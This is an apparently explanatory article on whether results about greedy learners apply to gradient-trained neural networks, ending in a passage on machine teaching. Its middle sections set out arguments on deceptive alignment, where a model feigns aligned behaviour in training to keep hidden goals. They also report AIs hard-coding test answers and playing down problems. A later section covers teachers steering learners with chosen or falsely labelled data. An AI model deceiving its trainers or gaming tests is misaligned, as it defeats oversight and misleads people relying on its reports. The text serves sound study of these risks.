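# Greedy learner models and gradient-based training: which assumptions hold

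## What a greedy learner is, and how gradient training differs on paper

A greedy learner always takes the option that looks best on its present estimates, and never tries another just to learn more about it. Several branches of theory, including those on repeated choice, teaching and repeated games, use roughly this kind of learner as their basic model. Nearly all present neural networks, including the large language models behind chat assistants, learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's internal numbers in the direction that most reduces the current error. The two descriptions sound alike, but whether conclusions about greedy learners also apply to neural networks depends on what each kind of learner does at each step.

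### The bandit problem and the greedy algorithm

The simplest setting in which a greedy learner can go wrong is the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. The rewards are random, and the learner does not know the arms' average rewards. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and observes whether the visitor clicks, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline.

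*Regret* measures what the learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If m is the average reward of the best arm, and mₜ that of the arm the learner picks in round t, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·m − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T).

A learner that gradually settles on the best arm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round falls toward zero. With linear regret, which grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing about the same amount per round on average.

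The greedy algorithm computes each arm's average reward so far, then plays the arm with the highest. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) treats it as the natural first attempt, since the same principle of choosing whatever best fits the data works well in ordinary statistics.

Suppose two arms return 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and otherwise return 0. A greedy learner tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better arm returns 0 and the worse arm returns 1. The better arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's average may fall towards 0.4 but always stays above 0 because one of its rewards was a 1. The learner therefore never tries the better arm again and loses an average of 0.2 per round. Averaged over all possible starts, the loss is at least 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 per round, or 320 units of reward over 10,000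 rounds. The true figure is higher because the learner can also get stuck after a tie. If both first trials return 0 and the learner breaks ties by a coin toss, it will stay with the first arm that returns 1, which is the worse arm with probability 0.4.

The greedy learner gets trapped because it receives no information about the arm it doesn't play. Foster and Rakhlin stress that the greedy rule would be sound if every round revealed the rewards of all arms, even though the decisions are still made in sequence. For example, an investor who buys one stock each morning can see from the evening prices how all the other stocks did. Knowing how the arms are related can also prevent the trap. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies a greedy learner that fits a model of all the arms to its past rewards by least squares and plays the arm that the fitted model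 ranks highest. If the learner in the two-arm example had known that the two average rewards add up to 1, playing the worse arm would eventually have shown that the other arm's average is 0.6. Slivkins and his coauthors also prove a general condition for when the greedy learner fails, and it fails in most of the standard bandit problems they examine.

The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means trying options that do not look best in order to learn about them. The crudest version, ε-greedy, plays a random arm in a small fraction of rounds. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) gives each arm a bonus that shrinks the more it is played, and plays the arm whose average plus bonus is highest. Foster and Rakhlin derive regret bounds that grow with the number of rounds T, ignoring logarithmic factors, as T^(2/3) for ε-greedy and as the square root of T for UCB. With 100 times as many rounds,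 the first bound grows by a factor of about 22 and the second by a factor of 10, while linear regret grows by a factor of 100.

### The taught student and the mean-based learner

In *machine teaching*, a teacher who already knows the right answer chooses the examples, and the student only draws conclusions from them. Suppose the student is looking for the point on a line where labels switch from "no" to "yes", and always picks the midpoint between the closest "no" and the closest "yes" it has seen. Two well-placed examples are enough, and the teacher can find them because the teacher knows the student's rule and the rule doesn't change.

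The *mean-based learner* comes from the theory of repeated games, in which a learner and an opponent play the same game round after round. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, and it rarely plays an action whose total is clearly below the best. Formally, for some small γ, it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT below the best, where T is the number of rounds. The learner may still randomise among actions with nearly equal totals, but an opponent who knows the rule can predict how its play will shift and exploit that.

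The greedy bandit learner, the taught student and the mean-based learner all act by applying a rule to a summary of the past. Experience doesn't change the rule, and an outsider can write it down in advance. In their basic forms, none of these learners chooses an action to gain information.

### Gradient descent, on given data and on its own

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training needs a *loss*, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on some batch of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly, and gradient descent moves all the weights the opposite way:

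θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) for the gradient, and η for the *learning rate*, a small positive number that scales the step. For example, if a single weight starts at 0, the loss is (θ − 3)², and the learning rate is 0.1, then the gradient is −6, the new weight is 0.6, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step applies the same formula starting from 0.6.

In supervised training, the examples exist before training begins. In its first phase of training, a language model goes through text that people have written and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is small when it gave the actual token a high probability. A poor prediction does not change which text comes next. The actual token also determines the loss that any other prediction would have received, so the trap in the bandit example does not arise. Jamieson's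 *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits* contrasts this kind of inference from existing data with the bandit learner's closed loop, where data collection and inference happen together.

A language model trained by reinforcement learning also influences the data it learns from. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a person or a program assigns the answer a reward, and the update makes rewarded answers more likely. The model's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its outputs, and training is *on-policy* when the current policy produces the answers. On-policy training has partial feedback, as in a bandit problem, because only the answers the model writes receive rewards. This similarity makes the comparison with greedy learners worth pursuing.

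Most such policies have the *softmax* form. Each option a has a score H(a), and the policy chooses it with probability

π(a) = exp(H(a)) / Σ exp(H(b)),

where the sum runs over all options b. Because exponentials are positive, no option with a finite score ever has a probability of exactly zero. A *policy gradient* method samples an action from the policy and then changes the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The tutorial *Gradient Bandits* (2019) gives the general update as

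θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(A),

with A for the sampled action, R for its reward and α for the learning rate. The gradient term is the direction in the weights that raises the probability of the sampled action, and the reward determines how far the step goes. The same formula works whether the policy is a short table of scores or a deep network.

The coding notebook *Gradient Bandit* gives the update rule for the smallest case, in which the weights are the scores of the arms. After a reward R, the score of the arm just played rises by α(R − B)(1 − π), and the score of every other arm falls by α(R − B)π, where α is the learning rate, π is the arm's own current probability and B is a baseline, usually the average reward so far. In the unlucky start of the earlier example, the better arm returns 0 and the worse arm returns 1. If both scores begin at 0, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, the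 first reward changes nothing, and the second raises the worse arm's score to 0.05 and lowers the better arm's to −0.05. The policy now plays the better arm with probability 0.475, whereas the greedy algorithm would never play it again. This probability depends heavily on the learning rate. At α = 10, the same two rewards would leave the better arm a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

The policy gradient learner's scores also represent only its tendency to play each arm, not an estimate of the arm's reward. A greedy learner, by contrast, stores the number 0.6 for an arm whose observed rewards average 0.6. This is one reason theorems about greedy estimation do not automatically apply to policy gradient learners. Bandit theory has no ready-made substitute for those theorems. Foster and Rakhlin leave policy gradient methods out of their monograph and remark that the existing guarantees require training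 data that already cover the relevant situations.

### Separate meanings of "greedy" and "myopic"

Discussions of gradient training apply the word "greedy" to the training step, to the choice of actions during training, and to the finished model. A *greedy step* is a change to the weights chosen only because it lowers the loss most right now. A plain gradient descent step is greedy in this sense if it is small. A *greedy choice* picks the option that looks best on current estimates, with no deliberate exploration. Training can take greedy steps without making greedy choices, as policy gradient training does when it samples its actions at random from the policy. A shop that fits a neural network to past clicks and then always displays the top-ranked product takes greedy steps and makes greedy choices.

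A finished model's behaviour is a separate matter, because its weights no longer change. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described bandit problems to language models in the prompt, the model's input text, and added the results after each round. In the main problem, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. In more than 60 per cent of 20 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 chose the best arm only a few times and then never returned to it, much like the greedy algorithm. GPT-4 did explore when the prompt hinted that it should, listed each arm's number of trials and average reward, and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

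Both versions ran at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from the model's choice of tokens. A model can therefore choose tokens deterministically and still explore among arms. The models date from 2023, so the results don't show how current models behave, but the experiment shows why the training rule alone does not determine whether a trained model acts greedily.

"Myopic" is also used in more than one sense. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) apply it to customers who read earlier reviews and buy whatever looks best, ignoring the value of the information their purchase would give later customers. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger use it for agents that give future reward no weight. In their example, pressing a button yields a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that is myopic in this sense presses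 it, even if it knows both rewards exactly and has nothing left to learn.

An agent that cares only about immediate reward has no reason to give up reward for information, which helps only later. But an agent that neglects information may still care about later reward. A route planner may minimise the travel time of a whole journey and still never test a road that its map marks as slow. A little foresight does not fix this neglect either. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), each agent makes several decisions in a row, so it can benefit from its own experiments. In the paper's two-armed model, where every trial carries a small penalty, regret averaged over the possible arms still grows linearly for any fixed number of decisions per agent.

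On-policy training of a language model is myopic across updates but not within an answer. When a complete answer receives a single reward, the update credits every token in it, including early ones whose use becomes apparent only at the end. But the basic update gives an answer no extra credit for being useful in later training. Xu and Hubinger caution that training that rewards only immediate results may produce a model whose reasoning is equally short-sighted, but does not guarantee it.

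### Four assumptions

To treat a network that learns by gradient descent as a greedy learner is to make four assumptions about it:

1. The learner does not explore, whereas a softmax policy keeps sampling options that do not look best, though nothing in the basic update directs those samples to the options about which least is known.
2. Each update is local and immediately useful, like the correction of a single arm's average after a trial; a gradient step is small and lowers the current loss, but it moves weights that also shape the network's outputs on other inputs.
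3. The learner remembers all past rewards and gives each the same weight in its averages, while gradient training carries its past forward mainly in the current weights and keeps no such tally.
4. The learner follows a fixed rule, as gradient descent does on paper, but the model that comes out of training may adapt to what stands in its input, with its weights unchanged, by a rule that nobody wrote down.

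## The view that gradient descent is itself greedy

Two AI safety arguments start from the fact that small gradient steps are greedy but reach opposite conclusions about whether training would give a model hidden long-term aims.

### Why the gradient step is the best small step

For a small change d to the weights θ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·d.

The last term multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's change and adds up the results. It equals ‖∇L‖ ‖d‖ cos φ, where ‖·‖ stands for length and φ is the angle between the gradient and the step. If the step has a fixed length ε, only the angle remains to be chosen, and the term is lowest at cos φ = −1, when the step points directly against the gradient. The best step is therefore

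d = −ε ∇L / ‖∇L‖,

which lowers the loss by about ε‖∇L‖. Gradient descent moves in exactly this direction, although practical training only approximates it, with gradients from small batches and rescaled steps.

Gradient descent does not move a weight whose gradient is zero, however useful that weight might become in combination with others, but a combination that already helps slightly can grow quickly. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is (1 − uv)², which is zero whenever uv = 1. If both weights start at 0, changing either one alone doesn't change the loss, so both gradients are zero and neither weight moves. If both start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss is still 0.99 after 10 steps, but it falls to 0.75 after 20 and below 0.01 after 30.

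### Features learned one at a time

Theorists also apply the word "greedy" to networks whose weights start very close to zero. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a network learns when it has a single hidden layer of neurons. At first, every neuron is dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. Each one slowly turns towards a pattern that matches the *residual*, the part of the target that the network does not yet predict. The first neuron to build up enough of a match grows rapidly, and the loss drops. The active neurons then settle on their best joint fit, which leaves a new residual for the dormant ones. This cycle repeats, so the loss falls in steps with plateaus between them.

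*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves, under assumptions about the starting weights, that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) performs a "greedy maximum selection scheme". *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) reaches a related result for models built on tensors (multi-dimensional arrays of numbers).

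These results support the greedy view of the order in which a network learns features, but not the stronger claim that early features block later ones. The networks of Kunin and colleagues train on squared error, and the error left after learning early features keeps pushing them to learn more, until no dormant neurons remain or the loss reaches a local minimum. An active neuron can even become dormant again. Dormant neurons also do much of their turning while the loss is nearly flat, so a network may be moving toward the next drop in loss during a long period without visible improvement. Kunin and colleagues prove an exact match between their description and gradient flow only for one simple class of networks, in the limit as the starting weights approach zero.

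### From early rules to hidden goals

The stronger claim is central to Thane Ruthenis's *Greed Is the Root of This Evil*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2022. Ruthenis divides what a network learns into a *world model*, which contains its concepts about the data, and the rules that turn those concepts into outputs. A rule can use only concepts that the network already has, and complex concepts build on simpler ones. The goal of training usually involves a complex concept, such as the kind of animal in a photograph, so the network learns that concept late.

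Each step of gradient descent has to lower the loss immediately, so training can't build the world model first and add rules once the right concept is in place, as a patient designer would. The early steps therefore attach crude rules to features that only correlate with the target, such as green backgrounds in pictures of cows. Once these rules work well, accurate replacements would lower the loss only slightly, and training would have to develop them from scratch. Ruthenis calls this *gradient starvation*, a term from machine learning research.

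Ruthenis expects a general ability to search for plans to appear late, when the network already has many crude rules. Redirecting this ability at the true training goal would mean rebuilding all the practical knowledge in those rules. Ruthenis compares this to modern geneticists, who know what a gene is but would still need a great deal of retraining to spread their own genes well if that suddenly became their only goal. Using the search to serve the old rules improves performance immediately, and the rules gradually turn into goals. After that, improving the search usually helps performance more than correcting the goals does. When the search becomes strong enough that the goals and the training target favor different behavior, training corrects the goals a little and then goes back to improving the search.

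This continues until the model understands that it is in training. It can then work out which behavior training rewards and behave that way to serve its own goals, which is called *deceptive alignment*. From then on, gains in ability raise its score without changing its goals, and it might interfere with its own training. Ruthenis considers this the strong default.

Several of these steps rest on plausibility alone. Ruthenis claims that a better search helps more than better goals, but offers only a comparison between people with IQs of 140 and 110, not measurements. Ruthenis also assumes that general intelligence is all or nothing. If planning ability grew gradually, a model would already be using it while its goals were still forming, and training could correct both together. Ruthenis leaves open how far training would correct the goals before the model could deceive.

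### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

David Wheaton also starts from purely local updates, but he puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1 per cent for AI powerful enough to transform society, if developers train it by roughly present methods. In his account, deception requires a model to know that it is in training and to care more about what it can achieve after escaping oversight than about what it gives up before. If a model cares only about its present task, extending its aims slightly into the future adds a competing concern that reduces its reward now, without making deception worthwhile. A model without long-term aims also gains no deceptive advantage from knowing that it is in training. The gradient therefore favours neither trait, much as the gradient of the loss (1 − uv)² is zero for both weights when u and v are zero.

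In that loss, small values of both weights already help a little, and the benefit compounds. Wheaton therefore has to assume that foresight and self-knowledge bring no reward through deception below some threshold, and that neither trait crosses it for some other reason.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether a tiny change to the synapses of someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future could make him devoted to the far future, and he thinks not. But he does not rule out that a series of small changes could have this kind of effect in a model. A large network has a huge number of weights, and people have poor intuitions about where small improving steps can lead in such a space, just as they can wrongly conclude that eyes could not have evolved.

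Carlsmith also describes a route to deception that Wheaton's threshold does not block. A model might develop a long-term drive, as one among many, for reasons unrelated to deception, and that drive might begin to produce some deceptive planning. If the planning earns reward, gradient descent can gradually strengthen it. Developers may also deliberately train models on long tasks. Wheaton expects this too, but only after training on shorter tasks has given the model the intended goal. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation would perform well in training partly to gain power later.

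Ruthenis's argument also has a gap concerning the time horizon. A rule about the present task gives a model no reason to deceive anyone for a later benefit, and Ruthenis does not explain how such a rule would become an aim that outlasts the task.

Ruthenis and Wheaton also disagree about when a model acquires the concept that the training goal refers to. Ruthenis considers a network trained from scratch on one objective until its loss is zero, while Wheaton considers a language model that has already trained on a vast amount of text, and so has concepts such as following instructions before it has any goals. Current language models train in this order, which favours Wheaton. But having a concept does not guarantee that training will base the model's behaviour on it, as the example of the geneticists suggests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely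 take unintended actions to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or playing down problems. These actions show that an early grasp of what people want does not ensure that a model will act on it, though they are not evidence of long-term aims.

Finally, Wheaton points out that a model has something to hide only if its goal and the training goal lead to different behaviour on some training examples. He expects those examples to correct the model's goal before deception can begin. Ruthenis expects the correction to be too weak, because the old rules already do so well. Research on classifiers can partly test this disagreement.

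### When an early shortcut blocks later learning

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. The effect depends on the shape of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For a yes-or-no task, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the *margin*, which measures how strongly the network's output favours the correct answer. The gradient with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once one feature has brought an example to a margin of 5, that example contributes about a seventy-fifth as much to learning anything else as it did at a margin of 0.

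Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a result for very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of the weights. Their setting has two classes, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and two features that overlap slightly across the examples. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

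dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

If the stronger feature becomes even stronger, the trained network responds less to the weaker one, even though it is as informative as before.

In one experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Each image also had a colour, which agreed with the label in 80 or 90 per cent of training cases but in only 10 per cent of test cases. After ordinary training, the network classified 23.7 per cent of the test images correctly, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers then replaced the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. This keeps the network from becoming extremely confident based on colour, so it continues to learn shapes from the examples. The network still learned the colours, but its accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent, compared with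 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images. The researchers used the test conditions to choose their settings, so the gain may be smaller when those conditions aren't known in advance.

The theorem supports the greedy view less than its name suggests. It concerns the end of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking from step to step. In their linear setting, the loss with its penalty has a single minimum, so any optimiser that reaches it, greedy or not, would end up with the same starved network. Spectral decoupling relieves starvation by changing the loss while still using ordinary gradient steps. The shape of the loss therefore explains starvation at least as well as greedy steps do.

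The preference for simple features has other possible sources. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compared networks with an ideal compressor, which looks for the shortest total description of a rule and the data it leaves unexplained. As the data grew, the networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features along the same path as the compressor. The ideal compressor is defined by its final result and involves no greedy steps, so greed is not needed to explain the path. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks with random weights already favoured simple functions before any training. However, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds, within a simplified model of training, that descent on the full data set, which follows the steepest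 direction exactly, favours shortcuts, while descent on small random batches favours the correct features. Most practical training uses small batches.

Starvation also depends on whether the shortcut ever fails during training. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. A shortcut was to check whether the largest of the five was odd or even. The researchers varied how often the shortcut was right in training, then tested the network on 2,048 sequences on which it was always wrong. A run counted as a success if the network got all of these sequences right at one or more checks during training. The table gives the share of successful runs, out of 30 in each case, for a network with one layer and one attention head (a unit that combines information from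 different positions in the input) and for a network with two of each.

| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the larger network's success to the same shrinking gradient that causes starvation. Once the shortcut handles 90 per cent of the examples with confidence, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the remaining 10 per cent supply most of it. By the end of training, the gradient from the 10 per cent was on average about 17 times as strong as that from the other examples in the two-layer network and about 9 times as strong in the one-layer network. In the one-layer network, however, the two groups' gradients still pointed in almost opposite directions, and the shortcut remained. With a heavier penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer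 runs found the true rule at the 90 per cent setting, but 15 of them later lost it. The networks are tiny and the evidence for the mechanism is correlational, but the experiment shows that the true rule can replace an early shortcut even when the shortcut works 90 per cent of the time.

This gives Wheaton's correction some support where training exposes the old rule's failures and the model has enough capacity to learn a better one. Ruthenis's starvation is more likely where the old rule succeeds on nearly everything that training checks. If the rule never fails in training, the model has no failures to conceal, but it may still do the wrong thing later, when the rule and the intended goal call for different actions.

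### Shorter paths and better optimisers

Ruthenis suggests that an optimiser that took the shortest path to zero loss, instead of the steepest, would more or less solve the problem of wrong goals, but calls the idea a pipe dream. In the discussion below the post, Jobst Heitzig proposed an approximation and suggested the name "stochastic cone descent" for it. At each step, the optimiser would choose from all directions within a fixed angle α of steepest descent, taking the one that moves least far from the starting weights or most directly back towards them. If α is 60 degrees, a small step of a given length still achieves at least half of the greatest possible reduction in loss, since cos 60° = 0.5.

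Ruthenis replied that this would be a change on the order of momentum or Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, and would not reliably remove the greed. Heitzig answered that neither method takes account of the distance from the starting point, and that his own method leaves every minimum of the loss where it is, whereas a penalty on that distance would shift them. This distinguishes his proposal from Adam but doesn't meet the objection, because every step still has to lower the loss immediately. The extra freedom only keeps the weights near their starting values, which does not help to build a concept that the network lacks. Changes to the update rule can still matter in other ways. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares update rules on tasks where shortcuts compete with more general rules, and finds some responses that the update rules share and others that depend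 on the optimiser.

The contrast between steep and short paths also disappears in some settings. Take a model with weights a and b and the loss (a + 2b − 5)². From a = b = 0, the gradient always lies along the direction (1, 2), so small gradient steps lead straight to a = 1, b = 2, the closest point with zero loss. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) extends this to some nonlinear models with more weights than training examples. The result requires that, near the starting point, the outputs respond neither too weakly nor too strongly to changes in the weights, and that this response not vary too much. If the upper bound on the response is r times the lower bound, the whole path of gradient descent is at most 4r times as long as the distance to the nearest perfect solution. The guarantee becomes uninformative as the lower bound approaches zero, which happens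 with the tiny starting weights in Kunin and colleagues' networks.

The very wide networks that Pezeshki and colleagues analyse also stay close to their starting weights, yet starvation still occurs in them. Ruthenis's argument therefore requires a direct route to a model whose behaviour depends on the right concept, rather than a short path through the weights. The distance between two sets of weights does not measure how direct that route is. In the same exchange with Heitzig, Ruthenis concluded that the alternative to gradient descent may be for people to design the system by hand.

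A better optimiser could also make things worse. Charlie Steiner objected in the discussion that developers cannot collect examples of an AI obeying them as they want, only examples that observers believe show this. A learner that fits those examples perfectly learns to satisfy the observers, if necessary by deceiving them. Some safety proposals therefore depend on an optimiser that stops at a simpler interpretation of the data, closer to what people meant. Erik Jenner made the related point that if training rewards a model for following commands literally, it will learn to do so even if it also understands what people really mean. The hard-coded test answers that Redwood Research describes fit these objections. They can earn full marks from a grader that only runs the tests, so training would favour them just as much with a less greedy optimiser.

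## The view that a gradient learner is a fixed rule that a teacher can steer

Ruthenis and Wheaton take the training data as given and ask where small greedy steps lead. In machine teaching, a teacher instead starts with the desired model and looks for data that will produce it. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, the share of examples on which the shortcut worked affected which rule the networks learned. If gradient descent is a fixed rule, a teacher who knows it can calculate each example's effect in advance and choose examples accordingly.

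### The smallest teaching set

*Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes the teacher's task as finding an optimal training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. The target need not be correct, so the mathematics is the same for a helpful teacher and a hostile one. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) mentions an attacker who sends fake clicks to a recommendation system, watches its response and uses it to mislead the system further.

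In the older, *batch* form of the problem, the teacher gives the student all the examples at once. The *teaching dimension* is the size of the smallest set that teaches the target. It is two for the midpoint student in the earlier threshold example. On a line from 0 to 1, a student who learned from random examples would need about 200 of them to narrow the gap between the closest "no" and the closest "yes" to 0.01. A student who could choose which points to ask about would need seven questions, because each one would halve the gap.

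Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *One-shot Machine Teaching*, write the general batch problem as a search for the training set D that minimises

distance(θ̂, θ*) + τ · cost(D).

Here θ* is the target model, θ̂ is the model that the student learns from D, and τ sets the penalty for extra examples. To compute θ̂, the teacher must predict the outcome of training. This is trivial for the midpoint student, but for a neural network it can take a full training run for every candidate set. The batch form also leaves out the order of the examples, although the effect of a gradient step depends on the weights left by earlier examples.

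### Choosing the next example

Liu and colleagues therefore let the teacher choose a new example before every step. Their student has a weight vector w, predicts the dot product w·x for an input x, and takes one gradient step on each example. The teacher has access to the target weights w*, the loss, the learning rate η and the student's current weights. It chooses examples to bring the student to the target in as few steps as possible.

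Let g be the gradient of the loss on the chosen example. The student's new weights are w − ηg, and their squared distance from the target is

‖w − ηg − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η (w − w*)·g.

The teacher cannot change the first term on the right, which is the distance before the step. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the *difficulty* of the example. For squared loss and inputs of length 1, it is the square of the student's prediction error. They call (w − w*)·g the *usefulness* of the example, which is large when the step points from the student's weights towards the target. The teacher picks the input and label that minimise

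η²‖g‖² − 2η (w − w*)·g.

The lowest possible value is −‖w − w*‖², reached when the student arrives at the target in this step. Difficulty counts against an example because a long step can overshoot or lead sideways. Difficulty matters most when the learning rate is high, because it is multiplied by η² and usefulness only by η. It also matters early in training, when gradients tend to be large. The teacher therefore tends to start with easy examples and move on to difficult ones as the student nears the target. Liu and colleagues saw this order in the images their teacher chose for a student learning to recognise handwritten digits. In another experiment, a student learned more slowly when it received the teacher's chosen examples in random order, so some of the benefit comes from the sequence.

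This teacher is itself greedy, since it minimises the student's distance from the target after one step and ignores later steps. On the first step, no other available example would bring the student closer. After that, a student taught with random examples has different weights, so comparing the two students requires a further condition. The student who is closer to the target now must still be at least as close after each receives the teacher's best next example. Liu and colleagues prove that under this condition their teacher is never slower than random examples. Squared loss meets this condition if the teacher can use any input up to a certain length.

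### When teaching is exponentially fast

A stronger theorem gives the speed at which the student approaches the target. It requires a linear student, a fixed learning rate η that the teacher knows, and a teacher who can construct any input of length at most R instead of choosing examples from a collection. The teacher makes the input parallel to the student's error, x = γ(w − w*), where γ sets the input's length. A linear student's gradient is always a multiple of the input, so the step runs along the straight line between the student and the target. If s is the slope of the loss with respect to the student's prediction, the step multiplies the error by 1 − ηγs.

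The theorem's condition on the loss is that, wherever the student stands, the teacher can find a γ and a label with

0 < γs ≤ 1/η.

The left side ensures that the step goes towards the target, and the right side that it does not go past it. If γs also never falls below some positive number ν, then after t steps

‖wₜ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ην)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖.

The error then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so if 44 steps reduce it to 1 per cent, 88 steps reduce it to 0.01 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that squared loss meets the condition, as do two common classification losses if the target weights are not too large.

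A teacher with less freedom can lose some of this speed. If it can only rescale and add examples from a fixed pool, it keeps the same rate, provided that these combinations can produce the direction from the student to the target. If it can rescale examples but not add them, the rate depends on how many directions the pool covers. The theorems on exponential speed do not cover a teacher that must use the pool's examples exactly as they are, which is the usual situation in practice.

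### A student with one weight

Take a student with a single weight w, the loss ½(wx − y)², and honest labels, which means that y = w*x. The gradient is x²(w − w*), so one step turns the error w − w* into

(1 − ηx²)(w − w*).

If the learning rate is 0.1, the teacher can choose x = √10, which makes ηx² equal to 1 and the new error zero, so one example is enough wherever the student started. *One-shot Machine Teaching* proves more generally that, under suitable conditions, one example and one step can bring a linear student to any target if the teacher knows everything about the student.

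If inputs can be at most 1, the teacher can at best multiply the error by 0.9 at each step, so the error takes 44 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its initial value. A teacher who can give false labels can avoid this limit. If the student's weight is 0 and the target is 2, the true label for x = 1 is 2, but a false label of 20 moves the weight to exactly 2 in one step.

All of this depends on the learning rate. If the teacher believes it is 0.1 but it is actually 0.3, the "perfect" example x = √10 multiplies the error by 1 − 3 = −2, which doubles it and flips its sign. Each repetition doubles the error again. With the smaller input x = 1, a learning rate of 0.3 multiplies the error by 0.7, so the error falls to 1 per cent of its initial value in 13 steps. Repeating x = 1 is much safer because it works for any learning rate below 2, whereas x = √10 works only below 0.2.

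The teacher can also recover from its mistake if it can see the result. If the error has gone from 1 to −2, then ηx² was 3, so the learning rate must be 0.3. An input of √(10/3) then removes the remaining error in one step. A single observation is enough to find the learning rate here only because the student is linear and its response contains no noise.

### Teaching without seeing the weights

The teacher in these examples reads the student's weights directly. Liu and colleagues also designed a *surrogate teacher* that has access only to the student's predictions. It estimates the usefulness of an example as the student's loss on it minus the target model's loss. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, this estimate is never more than the true usefulness. The surrogate teacher taught more slowly than the teacher with full access. With one type of classifier and different representations of the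 inputs, it did poorly, possibly because the estimate was too far below the true usefulness.

A second paper, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018), considers a teacher that has no access to the student's weights and represents each input by different numbers from those the student uses. The teacher tests the student on a few inputs, uses its predictions to build a copy of the student in the teacher's own representation, and applies the earlier selection rule to the copy.

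How well this works depends on the form of the student's answers. If the student answers with real numbers, each answer gives a linear equation in the weights, so the teacher can find all the weights by asking as many independent questions as there are weights. For example, a student with the weights 3 and −2 predicts 3 for the input (1, 0) and −2 for the input (0, 1). If the teacher's and student's representations differ only by a rotation or reflection, one exam at the start is enough, because the teacher can then update its copy alongside the student. Otherwise the teacher has to set an exam in every round, though it can reuse the questions.

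If the student answers only yes or no, the teacher can recover the weights only approximately. The teacher also needs to know the overall size of the weights, because doubling them all leaves every answer unchanged.

Even in this black-box setting, the teacher knows a lot about the student, including its loss, its update rule and the fact that its predictions are linear. The same method would need a billion exam questions for a linear student with a billion weights. A deep network's answers do not give linear equations in its weights.

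### Teachers who plan ahead

A greedy teacher can take longer than necessary even if it has perfect information. Comparing all possible sequences is impractical, since a pool of 10 examples allows 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, instead apply methods from control theory, which engineers use for problems such as finding the fastest path for a vehicle. The student's weights correspond to the vehicle's position and the examples to its steering. The student learns by gradient descent on squared loss, and both inputs and labels have a maximum size.

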